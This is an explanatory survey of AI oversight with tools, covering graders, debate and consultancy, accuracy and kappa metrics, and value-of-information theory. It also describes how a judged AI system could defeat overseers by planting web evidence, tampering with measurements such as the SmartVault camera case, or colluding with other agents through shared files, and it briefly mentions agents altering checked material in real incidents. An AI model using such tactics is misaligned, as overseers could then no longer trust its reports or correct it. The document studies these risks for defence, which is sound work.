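# Does access to search and other tools make AI overseers better judges of truth?

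## AI overseers, the tools they use and how their reliability is measured

AI developers increasingly use one model to check another. The first model writes an answer, a summary or a computer program, and the second judges whether it is good. Developers may use these verdicts to rank models, to filter data for the next round of training, or directly as the reward in that training. People did this work first and still do some of it, but human marking is slow and expensive. However, the checking model can lack the same facts as the model it checks. One remedy is to let it look things up, and researchers have begun to measure when that helps and when it does harm.

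Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, asked a language model who sings the theme song of the television show *Half & Half*, and it answered "Erica Campbell". Models that marked this answer from memory accepted it. But another marking model had a search engine. It wrote a query, summarised short extracts from the results, noted what was still missing and searched again, for three rounds. The sources it found credited Melonie Daniels, and it rejected the answer.

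An *overseer* is any AI system or person that checks the output or conduct of an AI system. A *grader* is an overseer that marks a single output as correct or incorrect, or gives it a score. A *judge* decides which of two answers, or which side of a debate, is right. A *monitor* watches what an AI agent does and flags misconduct. An agent is a model that acts through software, for instance by editing files. Much of the research literature calls nearly all of these overseers "judges". The overseer is often less capable than the system it checks, and methods that let a weaker overseer accurately supervise a more capable AI system are called *scalable oversight*.

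A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can recall from training without looking anything up. This knowledge goes out of date and covers obscure people and recent events poorly. A model may also fail to use what it knows. Badshah and colleagues observed a model that could answer a question correctly itself but, as a grader, accepted a contradictory answer. *Tool grounding* means letting an overseer base its verdict on evidence that tools fetch, rather than on memory alone. The *evidence channel* is the route by which outside facts reach the overseer, such as a search engine, a database or a test program.

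An overseer may need tools to check the state of the world as well as to find missing facts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that a written record can leave out the relevant parts of that state. For example, if an agent reports that it has repaired a program, a monitor that reads only the report can't confirm the repair. It has to run the program or open the files.

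### Debate and consultancy

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that a judge too weak to settle a question alone could still pick the right side after the debaters exposed each other's mistakes. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) assigned one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and had them argue for three rounds. The debaters either took turns or wrote simultaneously, in which case they saw only the earlier rounds. The judge, in most tests a weaker model, then read the transcript and chose an answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model propose an answer and let a critic agree or disagree with it, rather than assigning them opposing sides.

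In *consultancy*, one AI system argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge questions it for a fixed number of rounds before deciding. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with the consultant defending the right answer and once with it defending the wrong one. They acknowledge that this makes consultancy rather easy for debate to beat, since half the time the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. In *open consultancy*, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a chatbot user deciding whether to accept one model's answer is taking part in something with the structure of a consultancy.

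### Who holds the tool, and what it reaches

An overseer can be given tools in several ways, and a result from one arrangement may not hold in another. In the theme-song case, only the grader had the search engine. In Kenton and colleagues' reading-comprehension tasks, the debaters had the article and the judge did not, but all of them had a small tool that checked whether a quoted passage appeared in the article. With this tool, a judge can be sure that a quotation is genuine but not that the debater chose it fairly.

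The judge may also be a person who has no tools and relies on debaters that do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI debaters and consultants were given reference sources to cite, and human judges weighed their arguments. By contrast, the judge's instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) rule out code, search and calculators for everyone. They also tell the judge to mark a mathematical solution wrong if it relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, because the debater might cite a theorem that does not exist. The judge cannot look the theorem up, so solutions that cite real theorems without proof are marked wrong too.

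What lies at the other end of the channel matters as much as who holds it:

- The open web is the widest source. Its contents change, and almost anyone can add to them.
- A fixed set of documents is narrower, and the experimenter knows what is in it. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) pairs a judge that may open only the web pages on a supplied list with another judge that cannot browse at all.
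- A yes/no fact service gives the overseer less still. In the debate experiment of *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, the debaters held a page-long description of a fictional world. The judge could only ask, a few times per debate, whether the text supported a particular statement. Another language model gave the replies ("yes", "no" or "not addressed"), so the service itself could make mistakes.
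- A program that runs code lets the overseer test a claim by experiment, for example by executing a piece of software on sample inputs. It settles only what the tests cover.

Running code and searching are the commonest tools by some distance in the 34 tool-using overseers that You and colleagues coded by hand.

### Accuracy, false acceptance, kappa and calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and two graders mark the answers. Grader A approves all 100. Grader B approves 64 of the 80 right answers and 4 of the 20 wrong ones.

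*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that match the truth. Out of 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, grader A judges all the right ones correctly but none of the wrong ones, while grader B judges 64 right and 16 wrong ones correctly. Both have an accuracy of 80%. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) warns that when one kind of answer is much more common than the other, as in many safety tests, a grader can score well by always giving the more common verdict.

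A *false acceptance* is a verdict that a wrong answer is right, and the *false acceptance rate* is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts. It is 100% for grader A and 20% for grader B. Elasky and colleagues argue that a false acceptance does more harm in training than the opposite error, because accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Accuracy can understate how much an overseer has reduced its false acceptances. *VeRA* (2026) compares a single grader with a debate among agents on 195 candidate answers to mathematical problems, 137 of them wrong. The single grader accepted an average of 24.7 wrong answers per run (18%), and the debate accepted 3.0 (about 2%), while accuracy rose from about 73% to 88%. The debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the grader used one, so some of the gain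 may come from the extra computation.

*Cohen's kappa* measures how far two sets of verdicts agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two markers would agree if each gave verdicts at random but kept its own overall rate of approval. Grader A approves everything and 80% of the answers are right, so chance alone yields 80% agreement with the truth and kappa is 0. Grader B approves 68% of the answers, so its chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.68 + 0.2 × 0.32, or about 0.61, and its kappa is 0.49. *AdversaBench* (2026) sets out the usual interpretation, in which values above 0.8 are strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 are moderate.

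Raw agreement can look far better than kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The best of the 21 models in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the labels of a well-known chat benchmark 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51. When nearly all the labels are the same, however, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be very low even for markers who agree on the hard cases. This happened in the human check in *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), where one annotator endorsed 92.1% of an AI grader's verdicts, but the annotator's agreement with two colleagues was close to chance after the correction. The researchers sensibly treated this as a limited check. Kappa against human markers also measures agreement with those people, who may be wrong.

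*Calibration* is the match between confidence and correctness. If a grader gives 50 verdicts at 90% confidence, about 45 should be right; if only 30 are, it is overconfident. Looking things up does not necessarily improve calibration. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) found in *Confirmation Bias* that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were incorrect.

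If an overseer's confidence is informative, the overseer can use it to decide when to search and when to give no verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tests a grader that first marks from memory. It calculates its uncertainty from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "True" and "False". If the uncertainty is below a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the grader searches the web and marks again, and if its uncertainty is still above a second threshold, it gives no verdict and leaves the case to a person. The researchers set both thresholds using questions with known answers, to keep the error rate among the grader's accepted verdicts below a chosen limit, such as 20%. Searching made the grader less certain on 14–29% of questions.

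### Accuracy through trust

Grader A's 80% came entirely from the model it was marking. The same thing can happen in protocols that look much more like oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical protocol called OpenTrust, in which an AI agent argues for whichever answer it chooses and the judge always accepts that answer. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. An OpenTrust judge would therefore have been more than 90% accurate on those problems without checking anything, but it would be useless if the agent started to lie.

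Real judges come close to simply deferring to the model they are evaluating. In the open consultancies of Kenton and colleagues, the consultant picked the right answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the questions without an article and 71% of those with images. Judges scored well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong, so much of their overall accuracy came from the consultant usually being right. That accuracy therefore gives little idea of how they would do with a system that is often wrong, or dishonest. For this reason, Recchia and colleagues want researchers to test whether a protocol beats simple deference to the model.

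Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose a measure that does not depend on how honest today's models happen to be. They run a protocol twice on the same question. The agent argues for the true answer in one run and for the false answer in the other, and each time they record the judge's belief in the answer that the agent argued for. The *agent score difference* is

log p(true answer) − log p(false answer)

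If the judge believes the truthful agent with probability 0.8 and the lying agent with probability 0.6, the difference in natural logarithms is −0.22 − (−0.51), or about 0.29. (The probabilities come from separate runs, so they need not add up to 1.) A positive difference means that the agent is rewarded more for telling the truth. The judge can still be fooled, as it is here when it gives the false answer a probability of 0.6. OpenTrust scores log 1 − log 1, which is 0. A judge that ignores the agent and puts 0.7 on the true answer from its own knowledge scores log 0.7 − log 0.3, or about 0.85.

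When identical debaters write simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript whichever side counts as "the agent", so the measure rises and falls with the judge's belief in the truth. In consultancy, the measure may not track that belief. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure in a small experiment in which the agent had a calculator and the judge did not. They concede that the lying agent is a model instructed to lie, and that a system with its own reasons to deceive might lie better.

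### Three questions about the evidence

An overseer with a search engine has to trust the search results instead of the system it checks. The theme song was a favorable case because the right name was on the web and the model that gave the wrong one had no influence over what the grader read. Evaluating tools therefore means answering three separate questions.

Tools may not help even when the evidence is accurate, because an overseer can search for the wrong thing or misread what it finds.

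*Do tools help when the evidence is false?* Several fan sites might all give the name Erica Campbell and be wrong. Badshah et al. acknowledge that their searching grader does not assess how credible its sources are and cannot discount several that agree on a wrong claim. The error may be accidental, or it may be *planted evidence*, false or slanted material that someone has put where an overseer is likely to find it. You et al. add that outside text can carry hidden instructions to the overseer, an attack known as prompt injection.

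*Do tools help when the system being judged can influence the evidence?* An agent that can write to the web could edit the page its grader will consult. It could also change what a test or log records without changing the underlying fact, which researchers call *measurement tampering*. Several AI systems might coordinate without addressing each other directly, by leaving information in web pages or shared files that the others read. This is *collusion through the environment*. In all these cases, the judged system can influence its overseer through the evidence as well as through the answer it submits.

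## What theory says about evidence an overseer can check

### Why free information should help

The mathematical case for letting an overseer look things up predates AI oversight. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner who can gather information for free before deciding never expects to lose by doing so. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back through Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey.

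Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the result with a two-horse race. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2, and each horse has an even chance. Either bet loses 50 cents on average, so the best choice is not to bet. But horse A wins three times in four when it rains, horse B wins three times in four when the sun shines, and an accurate weather report is free. Someone who hears the report first can back the favoured horse and gain an average of 25 cents (0.75 × $1 − 0.25 × $2).

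In general, let *a* stand for an action, *e* for a piece of evidence that might turn up, and U for the payoff. Good showed that

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ E[U(a) | e] ≥ maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · E[U(a) | e]

On the left, the reasoner picks the best action for each possible piece of evidence, and on the right, it commits to one action in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because a reasoner who looks at the evidence can still take the action it would have taken anyway. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage as saying that the person is "free to ignore the observation". For an overseer, the actions are accepting and rejecting an answer, and the evidence is what a search returns. A search is worth something on average if it could change the verdict and nothing otherwise, although a particular search may still turn up something misleading.

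David Blackwell extended the idea in 1951 to comparisons between sources of information. One source is at least as useful as another for every possible decision if and only if adding random noise to the first would reproduce the second. A search engine whose results someone corrupts at random, without regard to the truth, is a noisier copy of an uncorrupted one. It is therefore no more useful than the uncorrupted one, but a user who knows how noisy it is can expect to do at least as well with it as without it.

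The benefit of noisy evidence depends heavily on the user knowing how noisy it is. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, describe a gambler who can listen to a tipster before betting. The tipster may be unreliable, but the gambler can still expect to gain from listening, as long as he has an opinion about how often the tips are right and bets accordingly. If that opinion is wrong, he may lose money steadily while expecting to gain. Hosiasson saw this in 1931. One of her two arguments shows that more evidence improves actual results, not only expected ones, but it assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies.

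Neth makes a similar point about a stranger at the racetrack who offers an opinion. The listener learns only what the stranger says, and the stranger may be lying or clueless. An overseer that opens a web page likewise learns only that the page contains a certain statement, and has to judge how far to trust it. Ahmed and Salow note that the economist John Geanakoplos showed in 1989 that taking a signal at face value can make free information harmful.

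The result also assumes that the reasoner is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Neth argues that nobody should be certain of this, and that a reasoner that doubts it will read the evidence correctly can be right to refuse it. Good himself pointed out in 1974 that the argument fails when one person decides whether someone else should have the information. A developer deciding whether to give a grader a search engine is in this position, and may have good reason to expect the grader to accept too much of what it finds.

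True evidence can mislead a reader that can't tell exactly what it has learned. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock whose hand can point to any of 60 positions, and a viewer who can place the hand only to within one position. If the hand points to 53, the viewer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer favours "even", but 53 is odd. If the hand points to an even position, the viewer favours "odd" for the same reason. Someone who glances at the clock before betting on odd or even will therefore lose every time. The case is contrived, and philosophers dispute whether perception works like this.

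### Debate and its last check

An overseer often can't look up the answer to a question, such as whether a particular 300-page contract is sound. Debate is a way to narrow such a question until what remains is small enough to check. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) bases the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their clearest example is counting prime numbers. There are 168 primes up to 1,000. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 169. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range. If she gives the true figure of 95, she is claiming 74 primes between 501 and 1,000, where there are only 73. Her opponent, Bob, points to the upper half. Alice splits it again, Bob again points to the part where her count is wrong, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge tests whether that number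 is prime and declares a winner, having done some addition and one primality test without counting the primes. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, which nobody could go through one by one, about 100 rounds are enough.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Their judge works in polynomial time, meaning that its effort grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. When a single system supplies an answer with a proof, this judge can settle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. When two debaters play optimally, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP. Irving and colleagues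 call the comparison an analogy. Real models don't play optimally, and experiments are needed to find out whether people can judge such debates.

The judge settles the prime-counting game with one primality test at the end. If that test were faulty, and Alice knew for which numbers, she could steer the dispute to one of them and win with a false count. Irving and colleagues state the requirement for debates in which the judge can't read all the material and the debaters show it small parts: "Debate only works if this revealed context cannot be a lie". Debating whether a coin landed heads is no use if nobody ever uncovers the coin. In their small experiment, debaters argued about which handwritten digit an image showed, and revealed a few of its pixels to a simple classifier that acted as judge. The experiment met the requirement by design, because the debaters could choose the pixels but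 not alter them. With six pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The 2018 theorem allows both debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need far more than any real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed this difficulty for problems whose solution a person could in principle verify step by step. One debater writes out every step, the other names a step it thinks is wrong, and the judge examines only that step. The honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments stays constant as the task grows.

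Their model is unusually relevant to tools because the judge settles the disputed step by consulting an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions. The oracle mainly represents human judgment, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it can also represent search results, camera and sensor readings, and the outputs of other software. The theorem guarantees that the verdict matches what the full computation would yield *with that oracle*. Zhang and colleagues observe that in such protocols the oracle's judgments define what is correct. If the oracle is a search engine and someone has planted its results, the debate will reliably reach the conclusion those results imply.

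Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of studies on caffeine and learning. The first debater excludes a study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. The opponent objects, so the raters read the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. This tests the debater's honesty about the study. It would not expose a fabricated study written carefully enough to show no flaws, unless the agreed procedure also included checking where studies come from.

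The theorem does allow for some noise. It covers computations in which shifting each of the oracle's answer probabilities by at most ε shifts the chance of a final "yes" by less than Kε, for some fixed number K. This protects against slight errors spread over many answers. It offers almost no protection when one decisive answer changes from "probably no" to "almost certainly yes", which is the change a planted page is meant to cause. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can work when the oracle is wrong on some subset of questions. The number of samples the judge must draw is constant in the sense that it does not grow with the task, but it is large. With K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step, so nobody could run it as written with human raters.

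With one AI system and no opponent, the overseer needs another way to find the weak step. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that a person checking one system's claim piece by piece will accept it when it is false, provided that each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the system responds. In their example, a conference organiser checks a schedule against fixed records of speakers and rooms. If the schedule violates one of its 20 requirements, a randomly chosen check has a 1/20 chance of finding the violation. The organiser would need 59 such checks for a 95% chance of finding it, so checking all 20 requirements would be quicker. An honest opponent could point to the conflict at once. Both methods rely on the records being right, and the 1/20 chance no longer holds if the system that wrote the schedule can also edit the records. In the debates about a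 fictional world described earlier, the fact service used as the last check could itself give wrong answers.

### A page that may be planted

A small calculation shows how much a corrupted source can cost. A judge has to accept or reject a series of answers, half of which are right. Unaided, it gives the correct verdict 75% of the time, for right and wrong answers alike. It can also open a web page about each answer. An honest page supports a right answer with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.2. If the judge simply follows the page, accepting when the page supports the answer and rejecting otherwise, its accuracy is

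½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.85

Now suppose that with probability *m* someone wrote the page to support the answer whether or not it is right. The chance of finding support becomes

- for a right answer: 0.9(1 − m) + m = 0.9 + 0.1m
- for a wrong answer: 0.2(1 − m) + m = 0.2 + 0.8m

A judge who follows the page is correct when it finds support for a right answer or no support for a wrong one. Its accuracy is therefore

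½ × (0.9 + 0.1m) + ½ × (0.8 − 0.8m) = (1 + 0.7(1 − m)) / 2

This falls below the unaided 75% once *m* exceeds about 0.29. At *m* = 0.5 it is 67.5%.

A second judge knows *m* and combines the page with its own independently formed opinion. At *m* = 0.5, the page supports a right answer with probability 0.95 and a wrong one with probability 0.6, so support favours the answer by only about 1.6 to 1. The judge's own opinion is right three times in four, or odds of 3 to 1, so the judge should reject an answer it thinks is wrong even when the page supports it. The page fails to support 5% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a lack of support counts 8 to 1 against the answer, enough to overrule a favourable opinion. The best policy is therefore to accept an answer only when both the page and the judge's own opinion favour it. The judge then accepts 0.95 × 0.75, or about 71%, of right answers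 and rejects 1 − 0.6 × 0.25, or 85%, of wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 78%.

| Chance *m* that the page is planted | Accuracy, following the page | Accuracy, knowing *m* and using own opinion | Wrong answers accepted, following the page | Wrong answers accepted, knowing *m* and using own opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 85% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 76% | 80% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67.5% | 78% | 60% | 15% |
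| 1 | 50% | 75% | 100% | 25% |

The informed judge never drops below 75%, as Good's theorem requires. Even when every page is planted, it loses no accuracy, because it knows to ignore them. The harm to the judge who follows the page comes from misjudging the source. Careful probabilistic reasoning does not prevent this if it starts from the wrong value of *m*. A judge who combines page and opinion correctly, but believes that all pages are honest, will follow the page every time and get 67.5% at *m* = 0.5.

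In this example, too much suspicion lowers accuracy less than too much trust. A judge who believes half the pages are planted when all are honest scores about 81% instead of 85%. A judge who believes all the pages are honest when half are planted scores 67.5% instead of 78%. False acceptances rise more sharply than accuracy falls. At *m* = 0.5, a judge who follows the page accepts 60% of wrong answers, compared with 25% for a judge who never looked at it.

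Two of the assumptions are generous. One is that the judge's opinion is independent of the page. A language model that learned the same false claim in training would tend to agree with the planted page, so its agreement would be weak evidence that the page is right. The same problem arises when an overseer counts sources. Three independent honest pages supporting an answer would raise the probability that it is right from 50% to about 99%. If two of them copied the third, the probability would rise only to about 82%.

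The other generous assumption is that planted pages support right and wrong answers equally often. Someone who wants wrong answers to pass doesn't need to plant support for right ones. If half of the wrong answers have planted support and all other pages are honest, a judge who follows the page is correct 65% of the time. If all the wrong answers have it, the judge is correct 45% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

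### When the judged system can act on the evidence

So far we have treated *m* as fixed, but it may not be if the system being judged can write to the places where its overseer looks. Good's theorem assumes that making an observation does not change the facts on which success depends. Wheeler uses an example from the economist Martin Osborne to show what can happen when another player reacts. Two players choose moves in a game without knowing which of two situations they are in, and each earns 2. If only the second player learns the situation, and the first player knows that she has, he changes his move and she earns at most 1.5. She would do better to refuse the information, even though it is free and true. Similarly, if an overseer is known to rely on a particular database, the systems it judges have a reason to change that database.

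*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents a thought experiment about an AI system that protects a diamond in a building called the SmartVault. The system controls the doors and other machinery, and its owners judge its plans by what a camera will show. Under one plan the diamond stays where it is. Under another a thief takes it, but something in front of the camera makes the picture look the same, so the owners rate both plans equally. Each camera or sensor they add rules out some bad plans, but a capable enough system might still find a plan that makes every reading look right without protecting the diamond.

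The system may represent internally that the diamond is gone, and Christiano and colleagues ask how to train it to report this. The obvious method is to ask it questions whose answers people already know and reward correct replies. But the system could answer these correctly either by reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person looking at the camera would believe. Both approaches give the same answers in every case that people can label correctly, so training rewards them equally, but their answers differ when the picture is misleading. Christiano and colleagues considered a series of more elaborate training methods and, for each one, described a case in which it could still fail.

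In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues made the same worry testable. They built four text datasets in which several measurements are supposed to show whether an outcome occurred. In some examples all the measurements are positive because the outcome occurred, and in others because of tampering. A detector has to tell these apart. The techniques they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left much room for improvement.

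Planted evidence and tampered measurements call for different defences. Suppose an AI agent recommends a piece of software and an overseer wants to know whether it is safe. If someone has published false reviews, the search engine is still working properly, and the overseer can still protect itself by checking who wrote the reviews and whether anyone independent agrees. If someone has altered the output of the security scan, the overseer has every reason to trust the result, and reading it more carefully won't help. The overseer needs a second measurement that the agent can't tamper with, or a scan that runs where the agent has no access.

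Collusion through the environment adds a second AI system. One agent might leave a note in a shared folder, and another agent assigned to review the first one's work might read the note and adjust its review. Each action may look innocent on its own. The agents need not run at the same time or agree on anything in advance. An overseer that reads only the two agents' outputs would see a recommendation and a reviewer's approval. In incidents outside the laboratory, AI agents have altered material that others would read or check.

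### Why collusion removes debate's safeguard

Debate depends on the two sides being real opponents. The game that Irving and colleagues define is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever raises one debater's chance of winning lowers the other's by the same amount. No arrangement could make both debaters better off, so they have nothing to bargain over. Irving and colleagues note that this remains true when the same debaters meet repeatedly and remember earlier debates. Bob exposes Alice's false count because he gains by it, and the judge can rely on his self-interest without trusting either of them.

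The judge loses this protection if both debaters value something besides winning, such as getting a certain kind of answer accepted. Bob then has a reason to overlook Alice's false step, or to attack a sound one and lose. In the prime-counting game, the judge would run a working primality test on a number about which Alice had told the truth, find nothing wrong and accept a false total. Irving and colleagues mention that a debater could interfere with the debate's software so that the game stops being zero-sum and both sides win. They reply that the opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but they are uneasy about relying on this. If the debaters are safe only because they have stayed honest throughout training, the arrangement may not survive a sudden large lapse. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) likewise list the possibility that advanced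 agents might collaborate to deceive the judge as a limitation of their debate experiments.

Access to tools makes it harder to rule out coordination between debaters. A developer can prevent two debaters from exchanging private messages during a debate, and the judge can read everything they say in public. But if both can read and write to the same websites or files, they can also coordinate there, and the transcript won't show it. Two debaters that are copies of one model might also react to a planted page in the same way without coordinating. The judge would see two opponents agree about a source and might take this as strong confirmation.

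### Could an honest opponent expose the planted evidence?

Defenders of debate can answer that an opponent can expose planted evidence like any other false claim. If Alice relies on a planted page, Bob can point out that it appeared last week, that its author does not exist or that every independent source contradicts it. An overseer with no opponent would have to think of these questions itself. This is a good reply, and in the example with *m* Bob's objections would help a lot, because the judge would learn which pages to ignore instead of only how many.

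This works only if Bob can discover that the page is planted and prove it. He may have no evidence except the page, and he may believe it too. A dishonest Bob could also claim that a genuine page was planted, so the judge needs a way to check the accusation, such as an edit history that neither debater can alter. The judge is then checking the page's origin instead of its content, and that check must be just as sound. Irving and colleagues also worry that people tend to assess arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. An opponent may therefore fail to change the judge's mind about a planted claim that fits what the judge already thought.

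A dishonest debater can also win through sheer quantity. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported in 2020 that some false arguments have no short rebuttal. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) summarises the problem, the dishonest debater presents a long, complicated chain of argument, and the honest one cannot find a concise reply. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to say which step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the extreme form, in which a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument that would take its opponent exponentially long to refute. Planted evidence could have a similar advantage, since it may take far less work to write a hundred linked pages than to trace where each one came from.

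A 2025 protocol called prover–estimator debate makes some progress on the general problem. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) report in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that it lets honest debaters win with about as much computing power as their dishonest opponents, given certain assumptions about the stability of the argument. But the protocol addresses the difficulty of finding a flaw in reasoning, and in an argument built on a planted page, every step may follow and only the starting point may be false.

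### True evidence that misleads

An overseer can also form a false belief from evidence that is entirely true. Suppose ten trials have tested a drug, and four found that it works. A consultant arguing for approval can cite those four accurately and leave out the rest. A tool that checks quotations would confirm all four. In a debate, the opponent can mention the other six. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater summarize all the evidence and the other be allowed to challenge any part of the summary. They are unsure whether this gives the right result when the pieces of evidence can't simply be added together.

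Holland and colleagues study a problem that remains even when the verdict is correct. In their example, a debater argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. Several true arguments would win the debate, so the debater can choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage, which the judge was not asked to decide. The judge reaches the right verdict but also comes to blame neglected maintenance. If the real cause was a design fault, the judge now holds a false belief even though the debater's arguments were true.

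Holland and colleagues make this precise using the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in which the debater reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. They prove that the debater's choices within this tolerance can reveal information about an unrelated hidden fact while barely affecting its chance of winning. Each round may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, until the transcript has revealed roughly everything about the hidden fact.

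The theorem is narrower than the bridge example because it measures how much the transcript reveals about something outside the question, not whether it creates a false impression. It does not show that a judge would notice the extra information, believe it or act on it. Holland and colleagues mention that one could instead measure how far a debater moves the judge towards a chosen belief, but they prove nothing about that measure. They do establish that a guarantee of correct verdicts doesn't limit what else an overseer takes from the evidence. This matters when people reuse a debate transcript for another purpose, such as an audit.

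They also propose a partial defence. The opponent may challenge a debater whose small inaccuracies tilt the same way over many rounds, even if each is acceptable on its own, and the judge then compares the debater's average with the oracle's. Under this rule, a debater that reports without any tilt still wins a true case with probability at least 3/5, and one that tilts its reports by more than a set amount wins with probability at most 1/150. The judge has to do more work and needs a reference value for every step to measure the tilt. The oracle supplies these values in the mathematical model, but there is no agreed neutral value for the choice of which inspection reports to show in an argument about a bridge.

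## Experiments with graders that can search or run code

The simplest test of whether a tool helps a grader is to have the same model mark the same answers with and without it. Several research groups have done this since 2025. Tools usually helped, but the effect ranged from a gain of 44 percentage points in accuracy to a clear loss, depending on the task, the instructions and whether the grader had learned to use the tool.

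Nobody in these experiments tried to mislead the grader or planted pages for it to find, and the models that wrote the answers could not change what a search returned. The results therefore bear on whether tools help when the evidence is no more misleading than the web usually is. The older experiments used models available in 2024, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the newer ones mostly used small open models. All of these are far weaker than the best graders of late 2026. The experiments all test the grading of finished answers, and none compares a monitor with and without access to an agent's files or logs.

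### A search loop, step by step

*TALE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2025) first described the grader that caught the wrong theme-song singer. Badshah and colleagues published the revised version, SAGE, in 2026. In another of their examples, a model had answered that Félix Hernández threw the last perfect game in major-league baseball, in August 2012.

1. The grader writes a search query from the question alone: "last perfect game in MLB history". It leaves the proposed answer out, because a query containing Hernández's name would tend to find pages about his game.
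2. A search engine returns three results, each with a title, a short extract and an address. The grader sees the extracts but does not open the pages.
3. The grader summarises them. Domingo Germán of the New York Yankees threw a perfect game on 28 June 2023.
4. It compares the summary with the proposed answer and writes down whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or leaves the matter open, and what is still missing. Here it notes that the answer looks out of date.
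5. It writes a new query in the light of these notes, "perfect game baseball MLB after 2012", and repeats the search, summary and comparison.
6. After three rounds it reads all its notes and gives a verdict of true or false with a reason. It rejects Hernández.

The proposed answer does not affect the first query, but it influences later ones through the grader's notes. The verdict instructions also let the grader use its own knowledge if the evidence is inconclusive, so a grader that searches may still rely partly on memory. Marking one answer takes ten model calls and three searches. With GPT-4o-mini, this took about 26 seconds and cost less than half a cent, while a verdict from memory took under two seconds.

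### Fewer wrong answers accepted

Badshah and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answer 300 questions from each of several public collections, then mark their own answers and those of the other two. When GPT-3.5 marked its own answers to AmbigQA, a set of deliberately ambiguous questions, it accepted 81% of them from memory and 64% with search. For comparison, the answers' average F1 score, which measures word overlap with reference answers, was 63%.

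A grader can accept the right number of answers and still accept the wrong ones. The SAGE results make it possible to check. There, GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer and found 67% of GPT-3.5's AmbigQA answers to be right. GPT-3.5's own verdicts matched GPT-4's on 67% of answers without search and 80% with it. Let *r* be the share of all answers that are right and accepted, and *w* the share that are wrong and accepted. Without search,

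r + w = 0.81 and r + (0.33 − w) = 0.67

so *w* is 0.235. Since 33% of the answers were wrong, the grader accepted about 71% of the wrong ones. With search the two totals are 0.64 and 0.80, *w* falls to 0.085, and the grader accepted about 26% of the wrong ones. The table applies the same calculation to all five question sets. Rounding in the published figures makes the results uncertain by several points.

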